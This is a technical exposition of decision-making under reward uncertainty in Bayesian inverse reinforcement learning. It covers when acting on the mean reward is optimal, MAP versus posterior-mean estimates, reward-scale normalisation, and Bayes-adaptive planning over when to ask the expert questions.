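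The proof so far covers policies that look only at the current state. It extends to policies that use the whole history, as long as nothing in the history is evidence about the reward function. In that case, a given policy produces each history with the same probability under every candidate. So the expected discounted number of times that it takes action $a$ in state $s$, written $\mu^\pi(s,a)$, is also the same under every candidate, and

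$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,\bar R(s,a)$$

This is again the value of $\pi$ in an ordinary MDP with reward function $\bar R$. In such an MDP, no policy that uses memory or randomisation does better than the best policy that depends only on the current state, so the mean-reward policy is the best policy of any kind.

The theorem can hold even when a policy reacts to observations. Chajewska and colleagues consider strategies in which the patient decides whether to continue the pregnancy after she sees a test result. The result is evidence about the fetus but not about her preferences. They can therefore find the best strategy, including what to do after each possible result, by putting her mean utility for each outcome into a standard algorithm for decision problems.

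If the history does contain evidence about the reward, an agent can behave differently under different candidates, and the counts become $\mu^\pi_i(s,a)$, with one set for each $R_i$. Averaging a product of two quantities that vary together gives the product of their averages plus their covariance:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\Big(\bar\mu^\pi(s,a)\,\bar R(s,a)+\mathrm{Cov}_i\big(\mu^\pi_i(s,a),R_i(s,a)\big)\Big)$$

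The covariance is positive when the agent takes an action more often under the candidates that reward that action more. Planning for $\bar R$ ignores the covariance. If the agent in the running example learns which candidate is true, it takes A half the time and B half the time. The first term is ½ · 1 + ½ · 1 = 1. The covariance is 4.5 for A and 4.5 for B, so the total is 10.

### The assumptions

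The theorem needs four conditions, some of which are easy to overlook:

- **The agent knows the dynamics.** The visit counts come from the transition probabilities, and they are not linear in them. If those are uncertain too, averaging them is a further approximation. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the theorem in this form: their learner knows everything about the MDP except the reward, and planning for the expected reward gives the policy with the highest expected return.
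- **No more evidence about the reward will arrive**, or the agent will not be able to act on it.
- **The agent is neutral about risk.** It ranks policies by their average return and ignores how much the return varies between candidates. Bajgar and colleagues add that this may not be enough where mistakes are dangerous, and Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, trade some average return for better results in the worst cases.
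- **The candidates share a scale.** The sum $\bar R$ has a meaning only if one unit of reward under $R_1$ is worth the same as one unit under $R_2$. Chajewska and colleagues give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0 for every patient, which is one way of choosing a scale. Boutilier warns that decisions based on an average of utility functions are sensitive to how one represents those functions.

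The theorem holds even if the agent's belief is inaccurate. The mean-reward policy is the best fixed policy given that belief, even when a flawed observation model has made the belief wrong.

### Losses measured over all states

Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem in terms of losses and claim more than the argument above proves. The loss of a policy $\pi$ at a state $s$ is $V^*(s,R)-V^\pi(s,R)$, the value the agent gives up there by not following the optimal policy for $R$. They measure the vector of losses at all states by its $p$-norm. The 1-norm is the sum of the losses, the 2-norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the infinity norm is the largest loss. According to the theorem, the mean-reward policy minimises the expected norm for every $p$.

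For $p=1$ this is correct. No loss is negative, so the norm is the sum of the losses, and the expected norm is the sum of the expected losses. The mean-reward policy minimises each expected loss. The claim is also correct for any single start state, where there is only one loss. But for larger $p$, the expected norm depends on whether losses at different states occur under the same reward function, and the proof doesn't deal with this.

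The claim fails in a small example that is not in the paper. The example has two unconnected states, each with a choice between actions a and b, and two equally likely hypotheses about the reward, H1 and H2. In state 1, a loses 1 under H1 and b loses 1.1 under H2. In state 2, a loses 1.1 under H1 and b loses 1 under H2. All other losses are zero. The expected losses are 0.5 for a and 0.55 for b in state 1, and 0.55 for a and 0.5 for b in state 2. The mean-reward policy therefore takes a in state 1 and b in state 2.

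| Action in state 1, state 2 | Losses under H1 | Losses under H2 | Expected 1-norm | Expected 2-norm | Expected infinity norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a, b (mean-reward policy) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a, a | 1, 1.1 | 0, 0 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| b, b | 0, 0 | 1.1, 1 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| b, a | 0, 1.1 | 1.1, 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The mean-reward policy is best by the 1-norm, but always taking a, or always taking b, is better by the other two. The agent that always takes a makes both of its mistakes under H1 and none under H2. The higher norms charge less for two mistakes made together than for the same two made under separate hypotheses. In this example, the mean-reward policy stops being the best at a $p$ of about 1.08. (Ramachandran and Amir let rewards depend only on the state. The example still works if each action leads to a final state with its own reward.)

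An agent that starts in one state, or in a state drawn at random from a known distribution, can ignore this problem. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) defines the loss over such a distribution, which makes it linear in the values again. The experiments in Ramachandran and Amir's paper use the 1-norm, so they aren't affected either. But *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) uses the infinity norm, counting a policy as near-optimal for a reward function only if its loss is small at every state. The optimal policy for the mean reward function isn't guaranteed to minimize the expected value of the largest loss across states.

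### Probabilities and weights

According to the theorem, a belief affects the choice of policy only through its mean. Stuart Armstrong (2020) notes in *Probabilities, weights, sums* that an agent maximising $0.5R_1+0.5R_2$ should therefore act the same way whether the halves are probabilities or weights, provided it won't learn anything more about the reward. The halves are probabilities if one of the functions is correct and the agent doesn't know which, as when an assistant serves one person whose wishes are uncertain. They are weights if both functions matter equally, as when an assistant serves two flatmates whose wishes conflict.

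Any two beliefs with the same mean are equivalent in the same way. One of Armstrong's examples replaces the two candidates with more extreme ones:

$$\tfrac12R_1+\tfrac12R_2=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac32R_1-\tfrac12R_2\right)+\tfrac12\left(\tfrac32R_2-\tfrac12R_1\right)$$

In the running example, the new candidates give 19 and −17 for A, −17 and 19 for B, and 3 for C under both. The means are still 1, 1 and 3, so the agent still takes C.

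The equivalence no longer holds when the agent can learn. If it is told which candidate is true before it chooses, it gets 10 under the original belief and 19 under the more extreme one. The assistant with two flatmates still gets 3, because there is no hidden fact to discover. An agent that keeps only the mean lacks the information to decide whether a question is worth asking.

### The mean or the most probable reward function

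An agent could optimise the most probable reward function, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, rather than the mean, but this can lower its expected reward. In the running example, when the probability of $R_1$ is 0.55, this agent takes A, whose expected reward is 1.9, instead of C, whose expected reward is 3.

A related rule takes, in each state, the action most likely to be optimal. In the running example it would never take C, which is not the best option under either candidate. Bajgar and colleagues use this rule while their learner is still choosing what to ask the expert, because it leaves a real chance of each action being right or wrong, which makes watching the expert informative. That reason no longer applies once the learner has finished asking and has to act.

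Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless argue for the MAP estimate. They object that the posterior mean averages over the whole space of reward functions, including infinitely many that are inconsistent with the expert's behaviour, so the optimal policy for the mean can be inconsistent with that behaviour too. The MAP estimate avoids this because it is a single reward function rather than an average over many. They also show that five earlier algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning amount to finding a MAP estimate, each with its own prior and likelihood. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) repeats their objection as a reason to avoid the posterior mean.

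Their main example is a chain of five states with a discount factor of 0.9. One action moves the agent one step right with probability 0.6 and one step left with probability 0.4. The other takes it to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 0.1 in the leftmost state, 1 in the rightmost and 0 in between, so the optimal policy always tries to move right. The learner knows that the three middle rewards are 0 and estimates the two end rewards from demonstrations that include the optimal action in every state. The policy for the posterior mean contradicts the demonstrations by staying in the leftmost state, whereas the policy for the MAP estimate matches the expert's. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean's policy also chooses the wrong action in the second state.

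Choi and Kim also ran tests on gridworlds. They divided each grid into regions, gave each region an unknown reward weight, and supplied ten demonstrations of 50 steps. The two methods used the same likelihood, and either the Gaussian prior from which the true weights came or a uniform one. These are the losses in value, measured with the true weights:

| Grid and number of weights | Mean, Gaussian prior | MAP, Gaussian prior | Mean, uniform prior | MAP, uniform prior |
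| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 × 24, 36 weights | 2.21 | 0.16 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 24 × 24, 144 weights | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 32 × 32, 64 weights | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 32 × 32, 256 weights | 0.90 | 0.77 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

The MAP estimate has the smaller loss in value in seven of the eight comparisons. Choi and Kim write that it was consistently better, both in value and in how close the learned weights came to the true ones, but this holds only for the Gaussian prior. With the uniform prior, the mean has the smaller loss in value on one grid, and its weights are closer to the true ones on all four (3.27 against 4.45 on the first).

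A simulated car race gave a similar result. Both methods recovered the preferences of an expert who liked to drive slowly. When the expert liked speed, the policy for the posterior mean took 33 steps to reach the goal, the MAP policy took 25, and the expert took 20.

### What the theorem promises

The theorem and the objection are based on different standards for a good policy. According to the theorem, the mean-reward policy has the highest return of any fixed policy, averaged over the posterior. It can still do badly under the true reward function, and it may not imitate the expert.

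Contradicting a demonstration is not always a mistake, either. Choi and Kim write the condition for a policy to be optimal as a set of linear inequalities in the rewards. If several reward functions satisfy these inequalities, so does their average. The posterior mean can therefore contradict the expert only if the posterior gives some probability to reward functions under which the expert made a mistake. The usual observation model is designed to allow for such mistakes, because people make them. If the expert is infallible, the better remedy is an observation model in which she never errs, and then the mean agrees with her too.

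The priors in the five-state chain also favour the MAP estimate. Choi and Kim centre normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 on the true rewards, which are 0.1 for the leftmost state and 1 for the rightmost, but they also restrict both rewards to the range from 0 to 1. This restriction leaves two nearly flat distributions with means of about 0.47 and 0.54. The prior means are therefore far from the true rewards, although Choi and Kim say they are equal to them. The peaks stay at 0.1 and 1, so the MAP method starts from the correct rewards.

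Assuming that an agent that tries to move past either end of the chain stays where it is, the Bellman equations imply that moving right from the leftmost state is optimal only if that state's reward is less than about 0.26 times the reward at the other end. The true ratio is 0.1, but the ratio of the prior means is 0.87. An agent with these priors would therefore stay in the leftmost state before seeing any demonstrations, and the demonstrations aren't strong enough to change what it does.

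The gridworld results are harder to dismiss, because they measure the loss in value, which is what the theorem is about, and the Gaussian prior was the true one. If the posterior had been right and the sampler had computed its mean accurately, the mean-reward policy should have had the lower loss on average over many such problems. One possible reason it didn't is that the expert acted optimally, while the observation model was for an expert who makes mistakes. Another is the sampler, which Choi and Kim say takes far more iterations to converge than their own method. They report no results for it on the two problems with the most weights. Oddly, the loss with the Gaussian prior was also four times as large with 36 weights as with 144. The results may well show that the MAP estimate is the safer choice when the model is slightly wrong or computing time is short, but they don't count against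 the theorem. In Brown and Coleman's Atari tests, agents trained on the mean did better in three games out of five, so the practical record is mixed.

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) report a test that separates the two standards. They generated 100 random gridworlds of 64 states each and gave the learner five noisy demonstrations of five steps each. They scored policies both on the true reward function and on average over a carefully sampled posterior. On their scale, a random policy gets 0 and the optimal policy gets 100 under the true reward function. Scores under other reward functions can exceed 100, so scores are comparable within a column but not across columns.

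| Policy | Score on the true reward function | Average score over the posterior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal for the true reward function | 100.0 | 64.0 |
| Optimal for the posterior mean | 75.4 | 112.1 |

The policy that is optimal for the true rewards is much worse than the mean-reward policy by the learner's estimate. The demonstrations cover at most 25 of the 64 states, and the posterior gives some probability to negative rewards in the others. The optimal policy isn't chosen to avoid those states. The learner doesn't know which of them are safe, and with the mean-reward policy it achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement over random behaviour.

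## Why the mean depends on the scale of each candidate

The mean-reward policy is the best fixed policy only if a unit of reward is worth the same under every candidate reward function. An agent that learns its goal from an expert's behaviour often has no evidence about whether this is true. Multiplying a candidate by 3 doesn't change which policies are optimal for it, so an expert who maximises it behaves as before, but its contribution to the mean triples.

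### Changes that preserve the optimal policies

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies the value of every policy by that number, so the best policy stays the best. Adding a constant to every reward also preserves the order of the policies, because it raises all their values equally. (This assumes that the process runs forever. In a task that can end early, a constant bonus per step gives the agent a reason to drag it out.)

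Potential-based shaping is a less obvious change. One chooses a potential, which is any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

In a maze, $\Phi$ might be minus the distance to the exit. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the agent then gains about one extra unit for each step towards the exit and loses about one for each step away. These bonuses can't change which route is best, because they cancel along a trajectory:

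$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0)$$

The total shaping reward depends only on the starting state, so it changes the value of every policy by the same amount. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping preserves optimal policies. Adding a constant to the reward is the special case in which every state has the same potential, as Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) note in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*.

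The full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies is much larger. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that each state can be given any new value, as long as the optimal actions attain that value and all other actions fall short of it, by any amount. In the running example, an expert with reward function $R_2$ picks B, and she would still pick B if C were worth 9 or −1,000 instead of 3.

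### What behaviour leaves open

If two reward functions give the same probability to everything the expert might do, watching her never changes the odds between them. For example, an agent that watches a perfect expert will never learn whether her reward function is $R_2$ or $3R_2$.

Economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices call this the identification problem, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the finding that choices don't uniquely determine preferences to papers from the 1990s. An expert who chooses noisily reveals more about her reward function than one who always chooses optimally. Under the standard model of noisy choice, her behaviour determines her reward function up to a shaping term, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026).

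The ambiguity is often harmless, because a policy that is optimal for every remaining candidate is also optimal for their mean, whatever their scales. Scale matters when no single policy is optimal for all the remaining candidates. This can happen because there is little evidence or because the agent has moved to a new environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a move can be very damaging when rewards depend on the next state. Evidence about the values of actions in the old environment may then not constrain their expected rewards at all wherever the transition probabilities have changed.

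### What averaging does to each change

Let each candidate $R_i$ have its own shaping term, with potential $\Phi_i$. The mean of the shaped candidates is

$$\bar R(s,a,s')+\gamma\bar\Phi(s')-\bar\Phi(s),\qquad \bar\Phi(s)=\sum_i b(R_i)\,\Phi_i(s)$$

The shaping terms average to another shaping term, so the mean reward keeps the same optimal policies. Adding constants to the candidates doesn't change the optimal policies either, because the constants average to another constant. In the running example, adding 100 to $R_2$ raises the three means to 51, 51 and 53, and the agent still takes C.

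Multiplying each candidate $R_i$ by a positive number $c_i$ instead changes the mean to $\sum_i b(R_i)\,c_i R_i$. Up to an overall factor, this is the mean of the original candidates under a different belief, in which $R_i$ has probability proportional to $b(R_i)\,c_i$. Rescaling a candidate therefore has the same effect as changing its probability. This follows from Armstrong's point that weights and probabilities are interchangeable for an agent that will learn nothing more.

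| Option | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | $3R_2$ | Mean of $R_1$ and $R_2$ | Mean of $R_1$ and $3R_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | −8 | −24 | 1 | −7 |
| B | −8 | 10 | 30 | 1 | 11 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

Tripling $R_2$ makes the agent take B instead of C, although $R_2$ still ranks the options in the same order. The agent acts as if it had kept the original $R_2$ and raised the probability of $R_2$ from ½ to ¾. Any factor above 11/7 makes it switch, as would a likelihood ratio above 11/7 in favor of $R_2$, so a careless choice of units can influence the agent as much as real evidence.

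### Where the scale comes from

Sometimes the scale comes from the range of the prior. The set of reward functions that explain a given behaviour is unbounded, so a uniform average over all of them doesn't exist, and the designer has to set a limit. The usual choice is a uniform prior with every reward between −1 and 1. This is simple, and the limit is informative if the designer knows what range is plausible. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) sets such a limit explicitly. Its robot considers a fixed grid of weights for different terrains, so it can learn that water is ten times worse than grass only if the designer included weights with that ratio.

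A uniform prior over a range of rewards also gives more weight to larger multiples of each candidate. Suppose the behaviour is equally probable under every positive multiple of a reward function. With $N$ separate rewards, the average multiple is then $N/(N+1)$ times the largest one that fits in the range. For 100 rewards that is 99%, so the prior in effect scales up every candidate until its largest reward reaches the limit.

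Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that the uniform prior isn't neutral about behaviour either. In a simple example not taken from their paper, an agent can stay in one state forever or move to another, where it must remain but has two actions to choose from. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, staying is best only if its reward is the highest of three independent draws, so under the prior, moving is twice as likely as staying to be best.

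The agent's assumption about how rational the expert is can also set the scale. In the demonstration likelihood, $\alpha$ and the rewards appear only as a product, so an agent that fixes $\alpha$ infers a larger difference in reward from a more consistent choice. This puts all candidates on one scale without extra work, and it is sensible if people choose more carefully when more is at stake. But some people are more careful than others regardless of the stakes. Suppose the agent learned $R_1$ by watching one person and $R_2$ by watching another, and doesn't know which of them it serves. If the second person's $\alpha$ is three times as high as the agent assumes, the agent infers $3R_2$ and takes B.

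Treating $\alpha$ as unknown protects the agent from overconfidence but gives up this source of scale. If the prior allows every multiple of a reward function, the data determine only the product of $\alpha$ and the rewards, and the prior alone determines how that product is divided between them. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a stronger result for paired comparisons in which a person's attention varies from pair to pair and she may have a default answer. Any reward function can then explain the answers, given suitable attention levels and defaults. Without defaults, any reward function that ranks each pair the way most of the answers do will fit. Neither more answers of the same kind nor a Bayesian prior helps unless something else separates reward from attention.

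### Normalising the candidates

A designer can also choose the scale directly, by normalising each candidate before averaging. Chajewska and colleagues' rule normalises the range by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. In the running example, it gives C a value of 11/18 under both candidates and gives A and B a mean of ½ each. The agent therefore takes C, however $R_2$ was scaled beforehand.

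However, the range depends on which options exist. Suppose there is also an option D, worth −8 under $R_1$ and −80 under $R_2$. No sensible agent would take D, but it increases the range of $R_2$ from 18 to 90, so every normalised difference between the other options under $R_2$ shrinks to a fifth of its former size. The normalised means become 0.9 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.77 for C, and the agent switches to A.

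Dividing by the standard deviation instead of the range makes the result depend on all the options, not only the two extremes. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, use this method for an agent that divides its belief between ethical theories, each with its own reward function. They warn that the plain average gives a theory undue weight if its rewards happen to be in "micro-utils" instead of "utils". In the notation used here, their agent chooses

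$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\sum_i b(R_i)\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

where $Q_i(s,a)$ is the value of the action under $R_i$ if the agent then follows the same compromise policy, $\mu_i(s)$ is the average of $Q_i$ over the actions, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance across actions, averaged over the states that the agent encounters. The aim is to give each theory influence in proportion to its probability, regardless of its units. Once the $\sigma_i$ are fixed, this is ordinary planning for a mean reward function with weights $b(R_i)/\sigma_i$, so the agent never rejects an action that is better under every theory. But the $\sigma_i$ depend on the policy, which in turn depends on the $\sigma_i$, and Ecoffet and Lehman give an example in which the calculation never settles.

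Irrelevant options can also distort variance normalisation. In one of Ecoffet and Lehman's tests, an agent can divert a runaway trolley from several people to one. A utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while a rule-based theory counts only those whom the agent harms by acting. With variance normalisation, the agent diverted the trolley in many cases. They then added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the other. This action is never the best choice under either theory, but it raised the utilitarian theory's variance so much that the agent often left the trolley alone. Deleting such options works in this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend the fix to more complicated cases.

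They also tested a voting method, in which a simulated voter for each theory has an equal budget to spend for or against actions. The doomsday action had no effect on the result. In one-off decisions, however, each voter spent its whole budget on its favourite action even when little was at stake, and the method almost never chose a compromise that was no voter's favourite. Option C in the running example is a compromise of this kind.

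A third way to normalise is to give two chosen outcomes the same values under every candidate. Fixing only one would settle the additive constant but not the scale. If doing nothing is worth 0 and C is worth 3 by definition, then $3R_2$ becomes $R_2$ again, and adding option D makes no difference. This method works well when the choice between the two outcomes matters about equally under every candidate, and badly when it hardly matters under one of them. For example, a reward function that gives 10 to A, −8 to B and 0.1 to C would have to be multiplied by 30 for C to reach 3, and it would then dominate the mean.

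All these rules are conventions that don't measure how much is at stake under each candidate. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest asking people instead, either for values on a common scale or for the right action under uncertainty. In the running example, one could ask the person responsible for the agent how probable $R_1$ must be before the agent should prefer A to C. An answer of 0.61 means that the two functions already share a scale, while 0.825 means that $R_2$ should count three times as much as it does now.

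### Evidence that fixes the scale

Some kinds of evidence can distinguish $R_2$ from $3R_2$. Skalse and colleagues work out what each kind leaves open when the agent has unlimited data from one environment:

| Evidence | Changes it cannot detect |
| --- | --- |
| Optimal behaviour | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, including rescaling |
| Noisy choices of action, with known $\alpha$ | Shaping |
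| Error-free comparisons of whole trajectories | At least rescaling, and shaping that shifts all returns equally |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories, with known $\beta$ | Shaping that shifts all returns equally |
| Choices between lotteries over trajectories | Rescaling, and shaping that shifts all returns equally |

(The table leaves out changes to rewards that the agent can never reach, and changes to the rewards of individual next states that preserve the average reward of the action.)

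Noisy answers can reveal more about the scale of a reward function than perfect ones. A person who never makes a mistake always prefers B to C, whether their reward function is $R_2$ or $3R_2$. If their mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta=0.1$, they prefer B 67% of the time under $R_2$ and 89% under $3R_2$. With enough repeated questions, the agent can tell the two functions apart, provided it knows both $\beta$ and the exact form of the noise. Skalse and colleagues caution that many other kinds of noise don't reveal the size of a difference in this way, and that people rarely fit the formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that the comparisons also have to cover the behaviour that matters.

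Choices between lotteries determine the ratios between differences in value within a candidate, but not the candidate's scale. Someone with reward function $R_2$ is indifferent between C for certain and a gamble that gives B with probability 11/18 and A otherwise. This rules out a function that ranks the options in the same order but gives C a value of 9, but not $3R_2$, which has the same indifference point. To compare candidates, the agent still needs a pair of outcomes whose difference in value is the same under every candidate.

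### Alternatives to one arbitrary average

Skalse and colleagues recommend checking whether the ambiguity matters for the task before trying to remove it. If it does, they suggest combining sources that are ambiguous in different ways, such as behaviour from several environments. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) has a similarly modest aim. It looks for a reward function that approximately preserves the other players' best responses but need not equal the true one.

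Lazzati and Metelli keep the average but change the prior. They bound the values of states and the advantages of actions instead of the rewards. This makes every policy that the expert might show equally probable in the environment where she shows it. For a perfect expert, the mean reward function is then, after rescaling, 1 for the action she takes in each state she visits and 0 for every other action there. All departures from her behaviour get the same reward, because perfect behaviour gives no evidence about which mistakes are worse. For an expert whose noise follows the standard model, the mean reward function is $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, the logarithm of the probability that she takes the action. This is her true reward function up to a positive factor and a shaping term. The shaping potentials are symmetric around zero under the prior, so they average out.

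Lazzati and Metelli use this prior to choose a policy and don't claim that real experts' reward functions come from it. In their simulations, the agent had to act in a grid where the arrow actions had been reversed, and its policy mostly replayed the expert's actions. That is reasonable when nothing else is known, but it involves little inference about the expert's goals.

In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss over all the reward functions that fit the evidence, and reporting that loss as a measure of how uninformative the evidence is. They test this on a simulated person, Alice, by estimating how much she prefers one driving policy to another. The true difference in return is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback leave every difference from −0.62 to 1.02 possible, so the method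 estimates 0.2, the midpoint, with a possible error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward function that fits could have given an error of 1.64. Reporting the possible error shows uncertainty that a bare average would hide, but that error still depends on the scale of the rewards. The paper assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and a wider range would make the possible error larger.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues would balance behaviours instead of reward functions, using a distribution under which the behaviours that two conflicting sources recommend are about equally probable, whatever the size of the numbers in each source. In their example, an assistant books one of four flights, which cost \$1, \$2, \$6 and \$9 and take nine, five, two and one hours. The customer's statement implies that each dollar spent lowers her reward by 1 and each hour of travel lowers it by 9. Her past bookings imply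 the reverse. The plain average selects the \$2 flight, but if the numbers from her statement were three times as large, it would select the \$6 one. They think the assistant should give some probability to reward functions that favour each of the four flights, and ask her before it books.

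## The Bayes-optimal policy and what it costs to compute

An assistant that can question its customer before booking a flight has to judge whether the answer would be useful enough to justify asking. The mean reward function doesn't help with that decision, because it scores each flight using the assistant's current beliefs, and a question is meant to change those beliefs. Solving the Bayes-adaptive MDP gives the Bayes-optimal policy, which accounts for such changes.

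### The belief as part of the state

Suppose the agent knows the dynamics and is unsure only about the reward function. A state of the Bayes-adaptive MDP is a pair $(s,b)$ of a physical state and a belief, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call a hyper-state. When the agent takes action $a$ in $(s,b)$, the process moves on as follows:

1. The world moves to $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$.
2. The agent receives a piece of evidence $e$, such as a noisy reward, an answer, or nothing at all. It doesn't know which candidate is true, so it averages the observation model over all of them: $P(e\mid b)=\sum_i b(R_i)\,P(e\mid R_i)$.
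3. Bayes' rule turns $b$ into a new belief $b^e$.

(The probability of $e$ can also depend on $s$, $a$ and $s'$, which the notation leaves out.) The chances of reaching the next pair depend only on the present pair and the action, so this is an MDP. The agent knows all of these chances, even though it doesn't know its reward function. In principle, it can therefore solve the larger process with an ordinary Bellman equation:

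$$V^*(s,b)=\max_a\Big[\bar R_b(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\sum_e P(e\mid b)\,V^*(s',b^e)\Big]$$

Here $\bar R_b$ is the mean reward function under belief $b$. Action $a$ earns $R_i(s,a)$ with probability $b(R_i)$, so its expected immediate reward is $\bar R_b(s,a)$. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) uses the mean under the updated belief instead. This doesn't change the value of any policy, because the expected updated belief equals the current belief.

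The mean-reward policy comes from the same equation with the belief held fixed:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[\bar R_b(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

The two equations have the same immediate reward, so an agent that acts on the mean is right about what each action earns now. Its only error is to assume that its belief will still be $b$ afterwards. If no evidence will arrive, $b^e$ equals $b$ and the two equations are identical, which is another proof that the mean-reward policy is optimal in that case.

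### Paying for an answer

Suppose the agent in the running example has a fourth action, which is to ask whether $R_1$ or $R_2$ is the true reward function before choosing among A, B and C. Asking subtracts $c$ from its total reward, and there is no discounting between the question and the choice.

If the answer is always right, the agent then takes whichever of A and B suits the true reward function and gets 10. Asking is worth $10-c$, compared with 3 for taking C straight away, so asking is better whenever $c$ is below 7.

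Now suppose the answer is right only 80% of the time. If the answer is $R_1$, the probability of $R_1$ rises to 0.8, and A has a mean reward of 0.8 · 10 − 0.2 · 8 = 6.4. The agent takes A, since C gives only 3. By symmetry, it takes B after the other answer and also expects 6.4. Asking therefore has an expected value of $6.4-c$, which is better than taking C immediately when $c$ is below 3.4. An answer that is right only 60% of the time would have no value, because the agent would take C after either answer. It prefers A to C only when the probability of $R_1$ is above 0.61, and the same threshold applies to B and the other reward function.

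The mean-reward policy never asks, however small the penalty $c$. Asking has a reward of $-c$ under both candidates, and therefore a mean reward of $-c$. With the belief held fixed, the agent's best action after asking is still C, for an expected total of $3-c$, which is less than the 3 it expects from choosing C immediately.

Suppose the agent can ask repeatedly, each question reduces its reward by 1, and each answer is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. (Independence is a generous assumption, because a person who misunderstood the question would probably repeat the mistake.) Each answer multiplies the odds of the candidate it names by 4, so the belief depends only on the lead, which is the number of answers for one candidate minus the number for the other.

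| Lead | Probability of the leading candidate | Value of choosing now | Value under the Bayes-optimal policy | Best action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 3 | 6 | Ask |
| 1 | 0.80 | 6.4 | 7 | Ask |
| 2 | 0.94 | 8.94 | 8.94 | Choose |

The values satisfy the Bellman equation. With a lead of 1, for example, the next answer favors the leading candidate with probability 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68 and otherwise cancels the lead. Asking is therefore worth 0.68 · 8.94 + 0.32 · 6 − 1 = 7, which is more than the 6.4 from choosing immediately. The agent keeps asking until one candidate is two answers ahead, which takes about three questions on average.

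Even in this small problem, the value of a question depends on what the agent could ask later, so an agent that plans only one question ahead stops too early. After the first answer, it assumes that a contradictory second answer would leave it with C, overlooking the option of asking a third time. It therefore values the second question at 0.68 · 8.94 + 0.32 · 3 − 1 = 6.04 and stops. Its expected total is 5.4 instead of 6.

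### Why exact solutions are rare

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is a decision process in which the agent can't see the whole state and has to infer the rest. The problem here is a POMDP with state $(s,R)$, where the agent sees $s$ but not $R$. In most POMDPs the hidden part changes over time, as a robot's position does when it moves in the dark. Here $R$ is fixed, so old evidence about it stays valid. This makes the belief easier to maintain, but the agent still has to plan over all the beliefs it might come to hold.

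The space of possible beliefs grows with the number of candidate reward functions. With two candidates, a belief is one number between 0 and 1, and with $k$ candidates it is a point in a space of $k-1$ dimensions. If a reward function has six weights and a designer allows ten values for each, there are a million candidates, and every belief is a list of a million probabilities. Lee and colleagues run into this problem when they divide continuous unknowns into bins.

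One could consider only the beliefs that the agent can reach from its present one, by searching a tree with a branch for each combination of action and outcome. With five actions and four possible outcomes for each, the tree splits into 20 branches at every step and has about ten trillion paths after ten steps. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues conclude that a search of the whole tree can look only a very short way ahead in most problems.

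Different paths sometimes lead to the same belief. Ten questions in the running example can produce 1,024 sequences of answers but only 11 beliefs, because the order of the answers doesn't matter. However, Guez and colleagues found that merging equivalent paths improved their search method only marginally. Computing each new belief also requires applying Bayes' rule, which itself takes a lot of computation when the evidence is a demonstration.

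Bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, are an exception. The Bayes-optimal policy computes a Gittins index for each option separately and picks the option with the highest index. An option's index is the guaranteed payment per step that would make the agent indifferent between taking the payment forever and trying the option first, with the freedom to switch to the payment later.

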